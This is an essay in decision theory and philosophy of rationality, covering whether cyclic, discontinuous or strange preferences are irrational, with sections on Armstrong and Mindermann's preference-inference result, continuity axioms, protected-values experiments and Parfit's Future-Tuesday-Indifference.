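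As Mamou reports, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because he cares about how the two are related in that choice. His preferences can be rational if he does, but they are irrational if he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and didn't care. The test is whether he would prefer staying home, having turned down Rome, over going mountaineering. He has to imagine this choice because he can never face it.

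Mamou objects that Dreier's test can give the wrong answer. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she likes Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she feels homesick. From best to worst, she ranks Rome after turning down the mountains, mountaineering, home, and Rome after turning down home. This ranking is consistent, yet she fails the test because she prefers mountaineering to staying at home in every case.

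Mamou's other counterexample is weaker. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she so enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome that, after turning down Rome, she prefers staying home to mountaineering. She passes the test, but Mamou thinks she passes for the wrong reason, because homesickness in Rome explains her choices. Her preferences are consistent, though, so the test gives the right answer even if it does not identify the reason.

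Dreier could reply by asking about every option instead of only about home. This would correctly clear Mauricette, who cares what she gives up to go to Rome. Mamou objects that it would also require people to make many imaginary comparisons. Three options have two versions each, one for each alternative, while ten options have nine versions each, which makes 90 outcomes. But Maurice only has to answer when someone points out an apparent cycle, so he doesn't have to go through the whole list before he chooses.

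If this defence of Hume works, an observer can no longer show that anyone is inconsistent from their behaviour alone. Grace accepts this and argues that preferences are more than patterns of behaviour. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting there. The other couple want to go on different outings, and neither will let the other drive. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably move once the couple settle their disagreement. Similarly, a twitching creature might have conflicting preferences that cause its twitches, and if it could notice and resolve the conflict, it would start to behave differently. The utility function Shah constructed would fit the creature's behaviour without describing what it wants.

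Grace's distinction allows strange preferences, provided the agent really has them. In her example, a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent, so it has no internal reason to change. A creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls does have such a reason, and she expects it to settle on about twelve.

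### Who chooses the description

Mamou's own defence of the moderate Humean is that Broome expects something from decision theory that is outside its scope. When decision theorists set out a problem, they assume that the description includes everything the agent cares about. In a textbook bet on the colour of a ball, for example, the outcomes are sums of money, so they assume that the agent does not care about the ball's beauty. Maurice cannot claim that both of his descriptions are complete. His preferences are irrational if the description with three outcomes is complete, but not if the one with four is. Decision theory can be used to assess his preferences under each description, but not to choose between the descriptions. Mamou thinks that a separate theory of representation should be used for that.

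The same assumption lies behind well-known evidence that people are inconsistent. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. But when the same programmes were described as 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, most preferred the gamble. These choices are inconsistent only if people care only about how many live or die. Someone who insisted that being saved differs from not dying could rank the four options without contradiction.

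Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory gives the same advice however finely we divide the outcomes, but this doesn't avoid the problem. Its formula takes the values of staying at home while looking like a coward and staying at home without looking like one, and averages them, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If these are worth 1 and 4 to Maurice and he thinks them equally likely, staying at home is worth 2.5, which places it between Rome at 3 and mountaineering at 2. He should therefore give a transitive ranking if we ask him about staying at home in general. But Mamou points out that Maurice was never choosing between home in general and something else. In each choice he knew what he would be turning down, and he judged home accordingly.

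Mamou concedes that someone might still refute the Humean at the earlier stage, where we decide which description to use. His defence therefore moves the disagreement to that stage without settling it. If Maurice alone decides which description is complete, he can always choose one that clears him of inconsistency, but if someone else may overrule him, we need to know on what grounds.

One proposal is that a person's preferences about their own preferences should decide which of their behaviour counts as inconsistent. The taxi rides between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose, which looked like a waste of time and money, make sense for someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. People also want food before lunch and not after it, and nobody calls that inconsistent. Cycles of dieting, overeating and fasting are more suspicious, but no sharp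 line separates them from eating more on some occasions than on others. We can't tell where to draw the line from a person's behaviour or from their ordinary preferences about food.

Suppose someone wants a certain amount of company each week, and so seeks people out on some days and avoids them on others. We could treat this as a mistake and say the person should either want company or not want it. We could treat it as a genuine preference for an average amount of company. Or we could treat it as a by-product of a more basic wish, such as the wish to feel connected to others. Company would then be valuable only as a means to that feeling, and television or a drug that produced the same feeling might do just as well.

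None of these treatments is right for every desire. If we treated every fluctuation as a mistake, we would have few preferences left. If we treated every fluctuation as genuine, each passing mood would become part of what the person values. And if we traced every desire back to a deeper one, we might reduce what the person values to a few simple quantities, so that enough delicious food could make up for losing all their friends.

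On this view, people can choose between the treatments by asking how they want their desires to work. Someone whose favourite film depends on their mood may want to keep their changes of mood, although they might like to control them better and avoid the worst ones. Their changing taste in films is then not an inconsistency, though it would be if they wished they had one settled favourite.

Judging preferences by a person's preferences about them allows a Humean to call some preferences mistaken without claiming that reason forbids them. But preferences about preferences can also conflict, or change with a person's mood, and the proposal doesn't explain how to tell whether they are consistent. It also allows strange values, since a person who cares about the day of the week and is content to do so has nothing to correct.

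### What an observer may assume

Observers cannot always ask people what they prefer, so they need another way to exclude explanations of behaviour like the one for the twitching creature. Some philosophers do this by assuming that people's desires are intelligible. David Lewis held that we should attribute to someone a basic desire for a long life, and not a desire for a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. He thought this even if both desires fit everything the person does. Susan Hurley likewise argued that consistency constrains preferences only if there are limits on what they can intelligibly be about. We can use such limits to decide which desires to attribute to people, but we need a further argument to show that someone who really had the Monday desire would be irrational.

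Others assume that an agent's goals are simple. A utility function that rewards an agent for each twitch it actually makes has to describe all of its behaviour. When an agent is good at getting what it wants, there is often a much simpler explanation, such as that a chess player wants to win. But people make mistakes, so an observer has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it.

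Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity is not enough to separate a person's preferences from their irrationality. They suppose that an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer tries to explain this behaviour with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce that behaviour.

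Without further assumptions, any reward function fits the observed behaviour, because the planner may ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour anyway. This is a problem for anyone who wants to help the agent. Whatever the helper does, under some reward function that fits the observations, the result falls short of the best possible by at least half of the largest shortfall that any course of action could cause.

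An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of both the planner and the reward function. They then construct three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every action scores 0 | Acts as they do, whatever the scores |
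| To act exactly as they do, which scores 1, while anything else scores 0 | Takes the action with the highest score |
| To avoid acting as they do, which scores −1, while anything else scores 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score |

The explanation in the middle row is the one that made the twitching creature a perfect maximiser.

To see why these explanations are simple, start with any explanation that fits. Running its planner on its reward function yields the person's behaviour, so a program for the explanation needs only a short addition to become a program for the behaviour. Going the other way, a program for the behaviour needs only a short addition to become a program for any of the absurd explanations. If K is the length of the shortest program and c is a small constant, then

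K(absurd explanation) ≤ K(any explanation that fits) + c.

So no explanation, including the true one, can be much simpler than the absurd ones.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposites. For any planner, we can define a reversed planner that treats every score as if it had the opposite sign. If we reverse both the planner and the reward function, the changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. The new explanation is only slightly longer than the old one. For example, the hospital administrator Robert may want to save lives and be good at it, or he may want his patients to die and be so bad at planning that he saves as many as he can.

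These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation had a one-character name and every other explanation took millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short programs for basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the highest score. They cannot define precisely which languages are reasonable, and call this a long-standing open problem.

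They also argue, without claiming to prove it, that the explanation we would find sensible is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify each of a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people choices like those of the woman who violated independence, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible explanation must include answers to such questions, and the person's behaviour does not provide them. If this argument is wrong, the sensible explanation might be about as simple as the absurd ones, but its opposite would still be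 a rival.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. An observer could penalise explanations that take a long time to compute, but the planner that ignores its reward function takes hardly any longer to compute than the behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, would also fail, because each absurd explanation keeps one of them as simple as possible. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd explanations, but an observer could then divide the situations a person might face into two groups and use a different absurd explanation for each.

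Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so people must already share some of these assumptions. They cite one promising method that first assumes people are rational apart from random errors, then adjusts the planner to fit someone whose errors are systematic. Lewis's preference for intelligible desires is a similar assumption.

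Looking inside the agent may also help show what it values. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of kings and tens, which only two more tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he does. Her call fits both aims, even though they are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would have to be sure that the part labelled "cards" represented the cards, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

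## Whether values must be continuous

People can make almost any values consistent by describing outcomes finely enough, so consistency alone does little to limit what a rational agent may value. One possible further limit is continuity, the idea that an agent's values should not change abruptly. This can mean either of two properties. Probability continuity is the axiom that, for any option between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle option. Outcome continuity means that a small enough change in an outcome makes only a small change in its value.

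An agent can have either property without the other. Suppose a student cares only whether she fails an exam, passes it or gets a distinction, and gives these results utilities of 0, 1 and 3. Her marks make no difference to her until they reach the pass mark, where their value jumps. But she satisfies probability continuity, since a one-in-three chance of a distinction and a two-in-three chance of failing is exactly as good to her as a pass. Someone who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays can satisfy it too, although how bad they find pain jumps at midnight.

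A gambler might compare two gambles first by their chance of the worst outcome, and by their chance of the next worst only to break a tie. When the money is certain, she likes each extra cent a little, so her values have no jumps. But she prefers a certain $5 to a 99.99% chance of $10. She would keep this preference at any odds short of certainty, because the gamble would still leave some chance of nothing. Gustafsson calls this rule Stochastic Leximin in *Money-Pump Arguments*. It satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and violates only probability continuity.

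Both kinds of continuity differ from simplicity, which means having few basic principles or a short description. "Save as many lives as possible, and use money only to break ties" is a simple rule, but it violates probability continuity because no sum of money makes up for even a tiny extra risk to a life. A smooth curve relating income to well-being could have forty bends and need a page of numbers to describe. Replacing it with three flat steps would make it simpler but introduce jumps.

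### A penny against death

Doubts about probability continuity usually come from cases involving death, such as someone refusing to risk death for $10, however small the risk. Refusing seems even more reasonable if the prize is a penny.

The continuity axiom requires less than it seems to. Suppose a person assigns a utility of 0 to an ordinary day, 1 to the same day with an extra penny, and minus one trillion to death. She should take the penny only if the added risk of death is below about one in a trillion. She would still satisfy the axiom if she considered death a trillion times worse than that. The axiom only rules out considering death so bad that no risk of it, however small, is worth taking for the penny.

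The usual reply, noted by Baron and Leshner (2000) in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, is that people take a risk when they cross streets to collect money. This does not quite settle the matter, because someone might cross the street for $1,000 and still insist that no risk, however small, is worth taking for a penny.

Independence makes that position hard to maintain. Suppose she accepts a one-in-ten-million risk of death for $1,000. By independence, she should also accept a one-in-a-billion chance of facing that gamble, with nothing changing otherwise. This gives her roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of $1,000 and a one-in-ten-quadrillion risk of death. If she would rather have a penny for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of $1,000, she should also accept that risk of death for a penny. To avoid this, she would have to give up independence, prefer even the most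 remote chance of $1,000 to a penny, or decide that she was wrong to cross the street.

A similar argument starts from small losses instead of small prizes. Larry Temkin argued that if chances of small improvements can compensate for risks of small losses, they can also compensate for risks of huge losses. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) shows that his proof is flawed but a better one is possible. The better proof assumes that the ordering is transitive and that we may substitute equally good options for each other.

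A series of incomes shows how small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose someone finds each income exactly as good as an even gamble between $1,000 more and $1,000 less. Then $49,000 is as good as even chances of $50,000 and $48,000, and $48,000 is as good as even chances of $49,000 and $47,000. Replacing the $48,000 in the first gamble with the second gamble gives a 50% chance of $50,000, a 25% chance of $49,000 and a 25% chance of $47,000. This new gamble is as good as $49,000, so by independence we can drop the part that yields $49,000 and scale up the rest, which leaves a two-thirds chance of $50,000 and a one-third chance of $47,000. If we continue down the series, $49,000 is exactly as good as a 98% chance of $50,000 and a 2% chance of no income. A more cautious person would demand better odds at every step, but she would still accept some smaller risk of ruin.

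In *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, Stefánsson (2021) considers people who maximise a continuous value, such as lifetime income, when there is no risk. He argues that, given transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, they cannot both accept compensation for small losses and refuse it for catastrophes. Anyone who wants to refuse compensation for catastrophes must therefore reject one of these principles or find a small loss that no odds could make acceptable. He also explores a weaker continuity condition that would let them refuse it.

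### Paying for tiny changes in risk

Gustafsson looks for a money pump against people who violate probability continuity. Suppose a woman who would never risk death for a penny faces a tiny risk of dying. She would pay a penny to remove the risk even if it were one in a trillion trillion, so the amount she will pay does not shrink towards zero as the risk does.

Other people violate the axiom in the opposite way, by preferring any chance, however small, of a wonderful prize to a modest good. An exploiter could charge such a person a fixed fee for a lottery ticket, make the ticket as unlikely to win as he liked, and so almost certainly give nothing in return.

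She pays to get rid of a risk, and the ticket buyer pays for a chance of a prize, so neither pays for something they could have kept for free. Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability. He allows that this may be less plausible than the principle behind his other money pumps. He also notes that a cleverer series of trades would not help, because someone who follows Stochastic Leximin violates probability continuity, but no exploiter can lead them to a sure loss.

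The woman might reply that death is infinitely worse than losing a penny, so the payment makes sense. Gustafsson answers that she should then pay any finite amount for an arbitrarily small reduction in the risk, which seems fanatical. But he concedes in a note that infinite differences in preference may justify such behaviour, and concludes that his argument is compelling if rationality allows no infinite differences. Critics of the axiom think rationality does allow them. Gustafsson shows how much their view commits them to paying, but they can accept this without being inconsistent.

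### Orderings that no utility function represents

"Lives first, then money" is a lexical ordering, named after the way a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that some lexical orderings have no utility function, even when there is no risk.

Say that one point (x, y) in a plane is better than another if it has a larger x, or the same x and a larger y. Suppose that some function u represented this ordering.

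1. For every number x, the point (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). There is a gap between these two utilities, and we can pick a fraction that lies in it.
2. If x′ is greater than x, then (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1). The gap for x′ therefore lies entirely above the gap for x, and the two fractions are different.
3. Every number x would then have a fraction of its own. But we can arrange all the fractions in a list, and Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the numbers on a line. So there is no such function.

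If the first quantity comes in whole units, the proof fails. For n lives and m dollars, with m at least 0, the function

u(n, m) = n + m/(1 + m)

gives the right order. Three lives and $99 score 3.99, while four lives and no money score 4. As a guide to risk, though, the function is useless. It makes the first dollar worth half a life, so an agent who maximised its average would accept a 10% risk of losing a life in return for a dollar.

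An agent who puts lives first would compare gambles by the expected number of lives and use expected money only to break ties. Since an expected number of lives can be a fraction such as 2.37, Debreu's proof applies again, so no utility function represents these preferences, and we need two numbers to describe the value of each gamble. The agent still satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and can always work out which of two gambles is better.

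### How continuity excludes gaps in preference

Besides excluding agents with infinitely strong preferences, continuity can also exclude agents who cannot compare some of their options. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved that under certain conditions an agent with transitive and continuous preferences must also have complete ones.

Suppose someone ranks one job offer at least as high as another only if its salary and free time are both at least as good, and has no view about other pairs of offers. Schmeidler's theorem uses two continuity conditions. The first is that if a sequence of offers, all at least as good as A, converges on some offer, then that offer is also at least as good as A. The second is that if an offer is strictly better than A, so is every offer close enough to it. Both conditions must also hold in the other direction,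 for offers that are at least as bad as A or strictly worse.

The job-seeker violates the second condition. An offer with the same free time as A and $1,000 more in salary is strictly better than A, but if it had one second less free time a year, she could no longer compare it with A. She could avoid this by counting an offer as better only when it has more of both. She would then violate the first condition, because offers with $1,000 more and ever smaller amounts of extra free time would all be better than A, but they would converge on an offer that she could not compare with A.

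Schmeidler showed that this had to happen. His theorem assumes that the agent strictly prefers at least one option to another, and that the options form a connected space. A space is connected if, however we divide it into two parts, one part contains a point that the other part comes arbitrarily close to. All combinations of salary and free time form a connected space, while the whole numbers do not.

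*A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness* (Giarlotta and Watson, 2020) separates the ideas in the proof. A set of options is closed if it contains every option that its members converge to, and open if, for each member, it also contains every option close enough to that member. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both closed and open.

Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, and collect all the options that are better than Y or worse than X. By the second continuity condition, this set is open. If we add the options exactly as good as X or Y, the first condition makes the set closed. But these options were already in the set, since anything exactly as good as Y is worse than X, and anything exactly as good as X is better than Y. The set is therefore both open and closed, and it contains X, so it must be the whole space, which means that every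 option is better than Y or worse than X.

Now suppose that the agent cannot compare A and B. We know that A is either better than Y or worse than X. We can assume that A is better than Y, since the other case is its mirror image. By the same reasoning, applied to A and Y, every option is better than Y or worse than A. B is not worse than A, so B is better than Y. Y is therefore worse than both A and B. The options worse than both form an open set, and the options at most as good as both form a closed set. These two sets are again the same, because if an option were exactly as good as A and at most as good as B, the agent could compare A with B. The set is therefore open and closed, and it contains Y, so it must be the whole space. But then A would be worse than itself, which is impossible. The agent can therefore compare any two options.

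Giarlotta and Watson show that we cannot defend the job-seeker's gaps by changing which offers count as close to each other. If an agent strictly prefers some options to others but cannot compare them all, any notion of closeness that makes her preferences continuous also splits the options into disconnected pieces.

Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proved a similar result for lotteries over a finite set of prizes. He assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, satisfy independence and include at least one strict preference. If they also meet any two of the following conditions, they must meet the third:

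- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **The Archimedean condition:** if P is better than Q, then P remains better after we mix in a small enough chance of any other lottery R.
- **Herstein–Milnor continuity:** if mixtures of P and Q are at least as good as R for a series of probabilities, this is still true at the probability on which the series converges.

The hard part is showing that the two continuity conditions imply completeness. Both concern mixtures along a straight line between two lotteries. Dubra uses independence to extend them in every direction, then applies Schmeidler's theorem to the whole space of lotteries, which is connected.

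Suppose someone cannot rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. She prefers lottery P to lottery Q because P gives more people a chance to learn to read and the same number a chance to live to sixty. If we mix into P even the slightest chance of a lottery that is worse for survival, she may no longer be able to compare it with Q. She would then violate the Archimedean condition without seeming at all fanatical.

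Assuming continuity can have substantive consequences, even though no finite list of choices could refute it. In *Completeness and transitivity of preferences on mixture sets*, Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2019) study two conditions that they describe as empirically non-falsifiable in principle. They show that these conditions rule out preferences that are transitive but incomplete, and preferences that are complete but not transitive.

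The choice between versions of continuity also matters, because continuity depends on which gambles the agent regards as similar. In *Preferences over rich sets of random variables*, Zimper and Assa (2019) study a person who regards two gambles as similar if they will very probably pay nearly the same. They show that if her preferences are complete and satisfy a weak form of continuity over a rich enough set of gambles, she cannot be averse to risk everywhere. So besides forcing a person to compare options, continuity can limit how averse to risk she can be.

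### Spectrum arguments

Philosophers also use long series of small steps to compare a few people's severe pain with many people's mild pain. One such spectrum argument starts with one person in pain of intensity 100. Each step makes the pain 1% less intense and multiplies the number of sufferers by ten. Each step seems to make things worse, since ten times as many people suffer almost as badly. After 460 steps, 10⁴⁶⁰ people have a barely noticeable pain, of intensity 100 × 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 0.98. If every step does make things worse, transitivity implies that this outcome is worse than one person in agony. Many people find this hard to believe.

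It may seem that we can resist the conclusion only by claiming that the badness of pain drops suddenly at some intensity. This is not so. Let the badness of n people suffering pain of intensity s be

s × n/(n + 1).

For any given number of people, a 1% cut in intensity reduces the badness by exactly 1%, so there are no jumps. But n/(n + 1) is always less than 1, so the badness never reaches s, however many people suffer.

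| Step | Intensity | People | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 98.01 | 100 | 97.04 |
| 3 | 97.03 | 1,000 | 96.93 |
| 460 | 0.98 | 10⁴⁶⁰ | 0.98 |

The first two steps make things worse, but the third makes them slightly better. Multiplying by a million instead of ten would not change this. Once 99 people are suffering, no number of people with a pain 1% milder can be as bad. The argument works only if enough extra sufferers can always outweigh a slight reduction in intensity, and outcome continuity does not imply this.

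A ceiling of this kind has an unattractive consequence. The first person in agony adds half of s to the total, while one more person added to a million adds only about a trillionth of s. We can avoid this for severe pains by removing the ceiling above an intensity of 50, so that the badness there is simply sn. Below 50, let it be

sn / (1 + n(50 − s)/50).

The two formulas agree at 50, so for any given number of people the badness still has no jump. A hundred people at intensity 50 have a total of 5,000, while the total for people at 49.5 stays below 4,950 however many there are. Every person in severe pain now counts in full. But anyone who uses this function has to explain why the ceiling begins at 50.

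### Whether people smooth out absolute values

Many people say they would never trade certain things for money. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca called the values behind such refusals protected values, and proposed that they express absolute rules about actions rather than judgements about consequences. This would explain why people who hold forests as a protected value tend to say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one. It would also explain why they refuse to buy shares in a company that cuts forests down, even if their purchase would not change what it does. Lim and Baron found protected values in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, and found that religion, race and parents' education did not affect how common they were.

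Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments to test whether these values are as absolute as people claim. In the first, an interviewer read 13 situations to 50 students and asked whether each could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. On average, 57% of the answers were no, ranging from 28% for eating tuna when the boats kill dolphins to 90% for a company dumping trash in a river. The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would justify the things they had ruled out. They managed this in about half of the cases, but on average only 23% of these counterexamples led them to change their answers.

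In another experiment, with 63 people, some participants had to find counterexamples to only half of the items. The share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% for those items and stayed the same for the others, so finding counterexamples to some values did not change their answers about the rest. Across the whole experiment, people reconsidered 51 protected values. They gave up 17 of them and kept 18 to which they found no exception. For the other 16, they wrote down an exception but still said that nothing could justify the action.

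Most of the exceptions involved trading like for like, such as lives for lives. Someone who puts lives first can make such trades without weighing lives against money, so this evidence does little to show whether people have lexical values. Two experiments on small risks address the question more directly.

In the first of these, 49 people imagined that they were officials deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. They considered 12 combinations of a benefit, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and a harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant. For each combination they rated 16 cases with different probabilities. They also said whether the harm was acceptable if it was unlikely enough, or only if there was no harm at all. This is how often they approved the wheat when the benefit was certain:

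| Chance of harm | Without a protected value | With a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People with protected values approved the wheat less often, but their approval also rose as the risk fell. If they had applied their rule strictly, the right-hand column would contain only zeros. The results could still reflect how people think about probability rather than what they value, since they may treat one in ten million as zero.

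In a final experiment with 52 people, Baron and Leshner varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. The participants considered ten harms, including extinctions and the painful deaths of dolphins, with between 1 and 125 instances of each. The amount of harm affected their answers about as much for protected values as for other values. When there was a one-in-ten-million chance of a single instance, people with protected values accepted the risk more than half the time, although they had said they would allow the action only if there were no chance of harm.

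Baron and Leshner call such values "strong opinions, weakly held". But their questionnaire may have encouraged graded answers, since it put small and large risks side by side in order and did not let anyone rate a worse case higher. People also accepted harmful actions about twice as often when they rated the cases before stating their general values. Baron and Leshner suggest that people who stated their values first may have tried to be consistent with them. If so, some of them became less willing to accept small risks, which is the opposite of smoothing out a threshold.

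Later research has questioned the finding that people with protected values pay less attention to quantity than other people do. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* replicated it in only one of two designs. In the other, people with protected values paid more attention to quantity. Their apparent insensitivity may therefore depend on how researchers ask the question.

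*Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that in environmental scenarios, people with protected values tended to prefer acting to doing nothing, so their values seemed to be duties to protect something as well as bans on harming it. Describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses changed the choices of people with few protected values, much as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. It made no difference to people with strong protected values, so the people with the most absolute values were the most consistent by this test.

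## Future Tuesday Indifference and other consistent but strange values

People with protected values refuse trades that others accept, but most of us can see why a forest or a dolphin might matter that much. Philosophers have also imagined people with consistent values that depend on something hardly anyone would care about. The best-known is a hedonist in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. During a Tuesday, he cares about what is happening to him as much as anyone would, but he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. Parfit named this attitude Future-Tuesday-Indifference.

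Hume would have looked for a false belief behind the choice, but the man in Parfit's example has none. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. Parfit allows that someone might sensibly choose the worse of two pains as a penance, to toughen himself or to gain wisdom, but this man has no such aim. He prefers agony on Tuesday simply because it will be on a Tuesday. Parfit says that this is no reason, and that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. By "irrational" he means only "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree, but he counts this as one of the clearest cases.

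Parfit adds two more characters, whose attitudes look more like ordinary ones. The first cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks of pain in 11 months' time, because at half weight the three weeks count as one and a half. Most people care less about a pain the further in the future it is, and Parfit thinks this is perhaps defensible. But he can't see how a pain could matter half as much because it will come in 53 weeks rather than 52.

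The other man is a Within-a-Mile Altruist. He gives generously after a fire or flood within a mile of his home, but cares little about victims who live a mile and a quarter away. He really does care less about people beyond the limit, and isn't just using it to keep his charity affordable. Parfit thinks it is irrational to care less about a suffering stranger because they are just over a mile away. He does not think it irrational to favour one's own community, or even to care about nobody else, though he calls that deplorable.

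### Strange tastes and arbitrary lines

Parfit makes the same two complaints about all three men: their concern depends on where or when suffering happens rather than on what it is like, and it draws an arbitrary line. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, argues that the first complaint would also condemn preferences that seem reasonable. My child's pain is no different in itself from a stranger's, yet it doesn't seem irrational to care more about it. Parfit argued elsewhere in his book that the boundaries between people matter less than we think, but few readers will give up their special concern for their children in order to condemn the Tuesday man. So the charge of irrationality has to rest on arbitrariness, and followers of Hume deny that a preference needs a reason at all.

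Arbitrary distinctions are harmless when they serve a further purpose. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defended Parfit's verdict in a blog post, *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007). A reader objected that someone might schedule all the week's unpleasant tasks for Tuesday to get them over with. Chappell agreed that this would be sensible even if Tuesday were no better than Thursday, since the tasks have to happen on some day. Likewise, a charity with limited funds has to stop giving at some point. Chappell objects to arbitrary distinctions only in what someone values for its own sake.

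A value is not irrational just because it is strange. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls defined a person's good by the plan of life they would choose with full knowledge and careful reflection. Rawls would first suspect that the man was neurotic, but he accepted that if the man really could enjoy nothing else, his good consisted largely in counting grass.

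Parfit's own view also seems to imply that the grass counter is not irrational, because he holds that the likes and dislikes involved in physical pleasures and pains cannot be irrational. Some people love cold showers and others hate them. Many can't bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. Thomas Nagel gives the example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon, and Parfit even calls this desire an excellent whim.

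Another reader asked Chappell whether the Tuesday man could defend himself by calling his indifference a taste. Chappell answered that a taste is about what an experience is like for someone, whereas a preference is a ranking the person endorses on reflection. Someone who likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla has a good reason to prefer getting chocolate. The Tuesday man has no such taste, because pain feels the same to him on Tuesdays as on other days.

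Someone could value only the lives of people born within five miles of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. He doesn't value them as a means to anything, and he gets no special pleasure from their company. He ranks every gamble by the expected number of these lives it saves, so he satisfies all four axioms. His values are idiosyncratic in that they are final and internally consistent, and depend on a distinction almost nobody else cares about. He would let any number of people born just outside the five miles die to save one born just inside, even if they were alike in every other way.

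### Whether the Tuesday man is inconsistent

Unlike the Pisa man's values, those of Parfit's hedonist change every week. To see whether this costs him anything, suppose he is due to have a minor operation on Wednesday. The hospital offers to do it on Tuesday evening instead, but without an anaesthetic, so it would hurt five times as much. When he cares about a pain in the normal way, he would pay $50 to avoid the one on Wednesday and $250 to avoid the one on Tuesday. We can compare Parfit's version, in which his concern returns on Tuesday, with a version in which his indifference lasts through Tuesday too. The table shows how bad each operation seems to him:

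| | Tuesday operation | Wednesday operation |
|---|---|---|
| Concern returns, judged on Monday | $0 | $50 |
| Concern returns, judged on Tuesday | $250 | $50 |
| Indifference lasts, judged on Monday | $0 | $50 |
| Indifference lasts, judged on Tuesday | $0 | $50 |

On Monday, he will pay a $20 fee to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, since this spares him a pain he would pay $50 to avoid. If his concern returns on Tuesday morning and covers the whole day, he will dread the evening's operation and pay another $20 to move it back. He then has the operation on Wednesday, as originally planned, but is $40 poorer. On both Monday and Tuesday, he would rather have had the Wednesday operation without the fees.

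He might keep his money by foreseeing on Monday that he will change his mind, but an exploiter can still make him pay. Suppose the operation is scheduled for Tuesday, and the hospital will let him postpone it that day to Wednesday for $10. On Monday he wants to have it on Tuesday, but he knows he will pay to postpone it. On Monday he regards the pain on Wednesday as equivalent to losing $50, so with the $10 charge, postponing would be as bad as losing $60. He would therefore pay $20 on Monday to make the appointment impossible to change, though he could keep it for nothing by turning down the postponement on Tuesday.

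These losses come from the change in what he wants and have little to do with Tuesdays. Podgorski observes that someone who prefers apples to oranges on Monday and oranges to apples on Tuesday will also pay to swap one for the other and then to swap back. So might someone who puts career success first when young and family first after having a child, and hardly anyone thinks that change is irrational. The money pump therefore shows that Parfit's hedonist plans his week in a way that loses him money, but it would show the same about many people whose values change for ordinary reasons.

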